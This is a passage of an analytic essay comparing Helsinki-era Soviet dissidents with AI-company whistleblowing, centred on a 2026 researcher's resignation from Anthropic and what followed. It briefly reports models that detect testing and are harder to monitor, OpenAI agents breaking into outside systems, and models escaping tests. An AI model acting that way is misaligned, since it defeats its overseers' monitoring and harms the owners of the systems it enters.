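While the movement lasted, it did much less for individuals. The Chronicle covered 424 political trials and recorded no acquittals. Benjamin Nathans wrote *To the Success of Our Hopeless Cause* (2024), a Pulitzer Prize-winning history of the Soviet dissidents. In an interview with Popp, in *And Yet, They Persisted*, he says that dozens or hundreds of people signed open letters and appeals to the Soviet government, none of which received a written reply. A few people did get relief, such as the two schoolteachers who won their jobs back in court.

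People who monitored the Helsinki agreement fared especially badly. Between February 1977 and June 1978, the Soviet authorities imprisoned twenty of them and stripped two more, who were abroad, of their citizenship, according to the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *Soviet Law and the Helsinki Monitors* (1978). By the time the Madrid review conference opened in November 1980, the KGB had arrested or exiled 44 members of five regional groups. Time's *Soviet Union Killing the Spirit of Helsinki* adds that many were imprisoned on trumped-up charges, such as rape or possessing weapons, that would discredit them with ordinary citizens. A confidential NATO paper (1982) noted that only a few activists were still free.

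The Moscow Helsinki Group disbanded that September, and the KGB had suppressed the Chronicle by the end of 1983. According to the Andrei Sakharov Foundation's *A new book “To the Success of Our Hopeless Cause”*, Nathans estimates that by the 1980s the authorities had forced more than half of the movement to leave the country, and most of those who stayed were in camps or internal exile.

Relief came mainly under Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985. Kortava notes in *Sometimes Protest Movements Are a Slow, Slow Burn* that hundreds of political prisoners returned home. Relief came too late for Anatoly Marchenko, a human rights activist who died in prison after a long hunger strike. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet Human Rights Under Gorbachev*, he died shortly before the authorities let Sakharov return from exile in Gorky.

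The dissidents wanted the Soviet state to obey its own laws, but at first it obeyed them less, and Nathans thinks their success with publicity was partly to blame. Although the KGB always got guilty verdicts, the trials turned obscure writers and scientists into martyrs. The KGB therefore relied less on courts and more on extralegal punishments, which followed no rules.

Western governments' assessments show how long this lasted. The Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *Implementation Report Findings and Recommendations 7 Years After Helsinki* (1982) found a "serious decline" in good-faith compliance by several states, including the Soviet Union. A British minister told Parliament that there had been no significant improvement in the first half of 1986 (Hansard, 1986) and called the second half "generally unsatisfactory" (Hansard, 1987). Hansard (1987) records progress only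 in July 1987, by which time the Soviet authorities had released most of the best-known Jewish prisoners of conscience and were arresting fewer Christians.

These governments had a political interest in finding Soviet breaches, though NATO had less reason to exaggerate in its confidential paper because it wrote it for its own members. If the assessments are roughly right, Soviet practice began to improve almost twelve years after the Final Act.

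Communist rule in Czechoslovakia collapsed in late 1989, and Havel, whom the state had imprisoned for his work with VONS, became president that December. The Soviet Union broke up two years later. Historians disagree about how much the dissidents contributed to the fall of either regime.

### Did the Helsinki campaigns bring change?

The political scientist Daniel Thomas argues in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the Helsinki Final Act changed the agenda of East-West relations and gave opposition groups a common platform. He thinks its human rights norms undermined one-party rule and contributed significantly to the largely peaceful changes of 1989, though he accepts that other factors mattered. In *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War* (2011), Snyder puts more weight on the network of activists across several countries, who made human rights a central subject of diplomacy.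 She credits them with influencing governments on both sides and helping to bring about better practices in the Soviet Union and freedom of movement for East Germans.

For this to work, dissidents had to supply evidence of broken promises, Western governments had to raise it, and Eastern governments had to want something from the West badly enough to make concessions. The last step looks doubtful in 1982, when most of the monitors were in prison or abroad. The historian Douglas Selvage offers an explanation based on the files of the Eastern security services. He found that the services had crushed organised dissent across most of the bloc by 1980–82 but could not destroy the network abroad, as summarised in *Deal-makers, Human Rights Activists, and the Everyday Politics of the Helsinki Process* (Pap, 2025). Its Western members kept lobbying, and Communist governments still depended on Western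 trade and credit, so the pressure could continue without the people who had supplied the evidence.

Bloed (2012), in *Book Review Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War*, is sympathetic to Snyder but thinks she slightly overestimates the Helsinki groups, even though he helped to set up one of them in the Netherlands and so has a reason to praise them. He points out that the Soviet government courted human rights organisations in the late 1980s because it wanted Western support for holding a conference in Moscow. An invitation to Moscow therefore did not prove that the guests had changed Soviet policy. Snyder herself acknowledges that the new Soviet leaders had concluded that their country could not develop without changing its human rights policies.

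Stephen Kotkin, a historian at Princeton when he wrote *Uncivil Society* (2009), thinks the opposition has received far too much credit. In the passage that appears in Far Outliers' *1989* (2023), he argues that outside Poland, and to some extent Hungary, civil society was more a result of 1989 than a cause of it. He gives four causes in Princeton University's *Perspective on* (2009):

- Communist states had promised a better life than capitalism and had plainly lost that competition.
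- Their leaders no longer believed in the system, and had borrowed so much from the West that they needed new loans to repay old ones.
- Gorbachev announced at the end of 1988 that Soviet troops would no longer protect them.
- Crowds and other events then set off a "political bank run", in which the regimes gave up when people tested them.

Kotkin's best argument is that the dissidents were just as heroic in 1979 and 1985, yet nothing collapsed. He also notes that the enormous demonstrations of 1989 took place in East Germany and Romania, which had feared secret police and little organised opposition, and not in Poland. If crowds needed years of organised dissent to prepare them, Romania should not have had such demonstrations.

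But something that has been present for years can still matter when other conditions change. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books describes 300,000 people on Wenceslas Square in Prague calling for Havel to become president, and calls the claim that dissidents did not lead the Czechoslovak revolution untenable. He also rejects the comparison with a bank, because states can live with heavy debts for a long time. He thinks East Germany might have lasted many more years if Gorbachev or another Soviet leader had chosen to support repression there.

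Both sides treat Gorbachev's refusal to use force as essential, so they disagree less than they seem to. Kotkin better explains why the regimes fell in 1989 and not ten years earlier. Charter 77 helps explain who was ready to negotiate with the government in Prague and why people trusted them. Helping to produce those negotiators was a smaller achievement than bringing down Communism, but it affected what replaced it.

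Nathans takes a similar middle position on the Soviet Union. He believes the dissidents drained the system of legitimacy by repeatedly showing that it would not obey its own laws, but that the economy's dismal performance probably did more. Gorbachev used some of the dissidents' vocabulary, such as *glasnost* (openness), and wrote in his memoirs that they had left traces "in people's minds". But his main aim was to reform the economy, about which they had said relatively little. Most dissidents also avoided politics on principle, and many criticised Sakharov when he won a seat in the new Soviet parliament in 1989.

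Sheila Fitzpatrick, a historian who was sceptical of the dissidents when she studied in Moscow in the 1960s, thinks Nathans may understate their influence. In the London Review of Books she suggests that foreign broadcasts of samizdat made educated people lose faith in the system, and that protests by Lithuanians, Ukrainians and others prepared the way for the country's break-up along national lines. She also sees harm to détente. Anatoly Dobrynin, the former Soviet ambassador in Washington, blamed its failure partly on the cycle of dissidents' reports, American pressure and KGB repression. If he was right, the campaign for human rights made it harder to negotiate limits on nuclear weapons.

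### What evidence would settle it?

Records of Soviet leaders' discussions from 1986 and 1987 would be particularly useful. If the leaders talked about Western complaints over named prisoners shortly before releasing them, that would support Snyder. If they talked only about the cost of the arms race and the need for foreign credit, that would support Kotkin, unless they also believed that Western governments would withhold the credit until the prisoners were free. Pap describes research by Oliver Bange that suggests a similar bargain, with Gorbachev's government making human rights concessions to get agreements on military security. Gorbachev's memoirs are weaker evidence, because he wrote them after he knew the outcome.

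Researchers could also compare pairs of prisoners, such as two men sentenced to seven years for similar offences in 1980, where Western newspapers wrote about only one of them. If the well-known man was usually released earlier, publicity probably helped individuals, whatever it did to the regime. The comparison would need to account for the KGB's harsher treatment of leaders, who were also more likely to be famous.

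Albania is a crude test of how much the Final Act mattered, because it was the only European state that stayed outside the Helsinki process. Communist rule ended there too, in the early 1990s, so a regime could fall without having signed the agreement. But Albania's Communists lost power later than most of their neighbours, after Albanians had watched the other regimes collapse. One country whose regime fell so late cannot show what would have happened if nobody had signed.

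The archives have revealed a good deal about what leaders said to each other but, according to The New York Review of Books, little about why ordinary people first went out into the streets. Historians who rely on them will tend to attribute events to leaders, because officials kept minutes of leaders' meetings.

The best-known dissidents are also a misleading sample. Havel became a president and Sakharov won a Nobel Prize, and both left books and foreign friends who made sure they were remembered. The KGB stopped many others much earlier. Fitzpatrick describes its policy of "prophylaxis", which meant calling in people who seemed to be going astray and giving them a talking-to. Suppose it did this to 1,000 people and 990 never typed anything again (the numbers are invented). A historian who studied only the remaining ten would find much courage and some lasting influence, and would badly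 overestimate how much influence the next person could expect to have.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

At least one AI whistleblower has had a much larger immediate audience than any samizdat writer. On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of text and other data.

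Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He used "superintelligence" to mean systems with superhuman abilities, which he expected would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power and resources, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He said the people building AI sincerely believed that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt.

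*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Coxon's argument as a claim that the companies' safety work is inadequate for the pressure they are under. He did not allege that either company's work was fake. Researchers see the hazards and continue because they think a competitor will move faster if they stop. Coxon believed that private companies should not make this decision alone, and he said he was leaving the industry.

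He did not accuse Anthropic of a particular breach either. In an interview the day after he resigned, he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would, because "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also said that models now detect when someone is testing them, which makes them harder to monitor.

The interview, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), explains what leaving cost Coxon. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before any of their stock vests, and he left after four. Kokotajlo had risked equity he had already earned, whereas Coxon gave up equity he could have begun to earn by keeping quiet for another two months. That is good evidence of his sincerity. He still held equity in OpenAI, which could in theory have given him a motive to damage a rival, but he accused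 OpenAI of the same recklessness, and his shares would probably lose value if regulators believed him.

Coxon's sincerity does not show that the danger is as great as he thinks. The most striking support for his view of the danger came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that other colleagues called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

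Hubinger's statement is an admission against his employer's interest, and he is well placed to know whether the company has a plan. His 10% estimate, by contrast, is a personal judgement about something that has never happened. He and Coxon had worked at the same company, so their agreement counts for less than agreement between two experts who had reached the same view separately.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also took Coxon's side, saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." As paddo points out, the facts were therefore not in dispute. An internal report would have told Coxon's managers only what they already believed. He objected to their decision to go on building.

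### The next three months

Amodei published an essay on 12 September, four days after the resignation. He called on AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly, and promised to give outside evaluators access to Anthropic's systems from inside the company. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match this. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay without making similar commitments, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

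A slowdown that depends on rivals acting together exposes them to antitrust claims. Four paying users of the companies' chatbots soon filed a proposed class action, claiming that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI had broken antitrust law by coordinating. OpenAI still went further, pausing training of its most capable models on 25 September and announcing three days later that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns.

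In September, President Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax". Then, on 29 September, he signed an accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies committed to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. These measures are sensible, and an auditor might have been able to examine the pressures Coxon described. But the accord was voluntary, and the White House preferred it to new regulation.

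Congress did not make any of it compulsory. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the Democrat working with him, said their talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the committee would not act before the November election. Members of Congress made further proposals in the autumn, but none had become law by 4 December.

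On 30 November Amodei announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

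Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how soon very powerful AI may arrive, estimated the effect of the six-week training delay in "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'", published in December. Their median estimate was that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay's length. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's researchers can do other work during the delay and its competitors don't have to wait at all. The estimate comes from a model with uncertain assumptions, but even if the true figure were ten times higher, the delay would postpone those capabilities by at most about a month.

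The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the six weeks well. Better security might stop someone from stealing the model, which would matter however soon the next one arrived. Outsiders would need to know what Anthropic fixed, and whether it would have started training on time if the fixes had taken longer.

### What came after the resignation, and what came from it

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News. By 13 September paddo counted 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had received. The evidence that Coxon influenced later events varies a great deal from one event to another.

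Hubinger's post and Amodei's statement of agreement were responses to Coxon, since both named him. Altman's pledge was a response to Amodei's essay. The essay is less clearly a response to Coxon. He probably affected its timing, but a company is unlikely to plan inside access for evaluators in four days, and Anthropic had said before the resignation that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". A draft dated August would show that Amodei had meant to publish anyway.

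OpenAI had other reasons to pause training. In September it disclosed that its agents had broken into or probed outside systems, including American and Australian government websites. The *New York Times* also reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing. Any of this might have led to a pause even if Coxon had stayed in his job. The incidents may also explain why so many people took notice of him, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted over the summer that their models had escaped from tests.

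On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws on certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. The resignation cannot explain why the bills existed, because the legislature had to pass them before Newsom could sign them.

Nobody outside Anthropic can say how much Coxon contributed to the company's training delay. Amodei ruled out an incident as the cause, but he could have acted because of employees' worries, public pressure, his own beliefs or all three. Internal messages about the decision would help answer the question, as would evidence that researchers had threatened to leave as Coxon did, since a company that depends on a few hundred specialists has more to fear from their departure than from 169 million views.

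### The four results at AI companies

Coxon's resignation was not typical of disclosures by AI insiders, and two earlier ones did better on some of the four results.

| Disclosure | Reliable record | Relief for individuals | Changed practice | Change in who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Strong: signed documents | Yes: OpenAI promised not to cancel vested equity and released many former staff | Yes: OpenAI removed the clauses from its standard papers | No |
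| Meta's chatbot policy | Strong: Meta confirmed the document | None known | Yes: Meta revised the policy | No |
| Coxon's resignation | Mixed: an opinion, though senior colleagues agreed with it | He did not ask for any | Possibly: promises, outside access and a training delay | No |

The Soviet and Czechoslovak dissidents built an excellent record but waited many years for changes in practice. An AI company may change a practice within days of a good document becoming public, as OpenAI did when it reversed its exit agreements in less than a week. This is partly because these companies need employees and customers, and partly because the changes were easy to make.

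If Coxon helped bring about a change that demanded more of Anthropic, it was most likely the company's promise to let evaluators inside. Anthropic kept that promise about a month later by giving METR's staff access. It is not yet clear whether the access will change any decision about a model.

No disclosure has yet changed who has the final say over training a model. Companies still do, even under the White House accord. SB 53 gave California some power to enforce companies' published safety frameworks, but it does not let officials stop a company from building a dangerous model. There has therefore been least progress on Coxon's main demand, that private companies should not decide alone.

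The public cases are a biased sample here too. An employee who gave up after a discouraging talk with a manager left no trace, like the people the KGB warned. The same is true of an employee whose manager agreed and quietly delayed a release. Counting only famous resignations could therefore make reporting inside a company look either more or less useful than it is.

### Years and months

Psychiatrists voted to condemn Soviet abuses six years after Bukovsky sent out his dossier. The Moscow Helsinki Group began work in May 1976, and Western governments saw a clear improvement about eleven years later. Communist rule in Czechoslovakia ended almost thirteen years after Charter 77 appeared. A prisoner released in 1987 was still alive to benefit, and a reliable record from 1977 could still embarrass the Soviet government ten years later, because the camps and the criminal code had changed so little.

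An AI employee cannot count on evidence staying relevant while they collect it. OpenAI released its first model with a "High" cybersecurity rating in February 2026 and declared Astra "Critical", the next level up, seven months later, on 1 September. The Soviet authorities took longer than that to bring Kovalyov to trial after they arrested him. An employee who spent those months collecting evidence that the February model's safeguards were too weak might have ended up with excellent evidence about a model that was no longer the main concern.

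A record of how managers responded to warnings about one model may help people judge how they will respond to warnings about the next, since managers change less often than models. Evidence about a test result goes out of date quickly unless the company reuses the same safeguards.

Companies' commitments can change just as fast. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development under certain conditions, and in November it voluntarily delayed a training run. A critic who judged the company by its January policy would have had to revise that judgment twice within the year. The dissidents could quote the same covenants for more than a decade, but whistleblowers and their readers will have to keep checking whether the promises made in September still hold.
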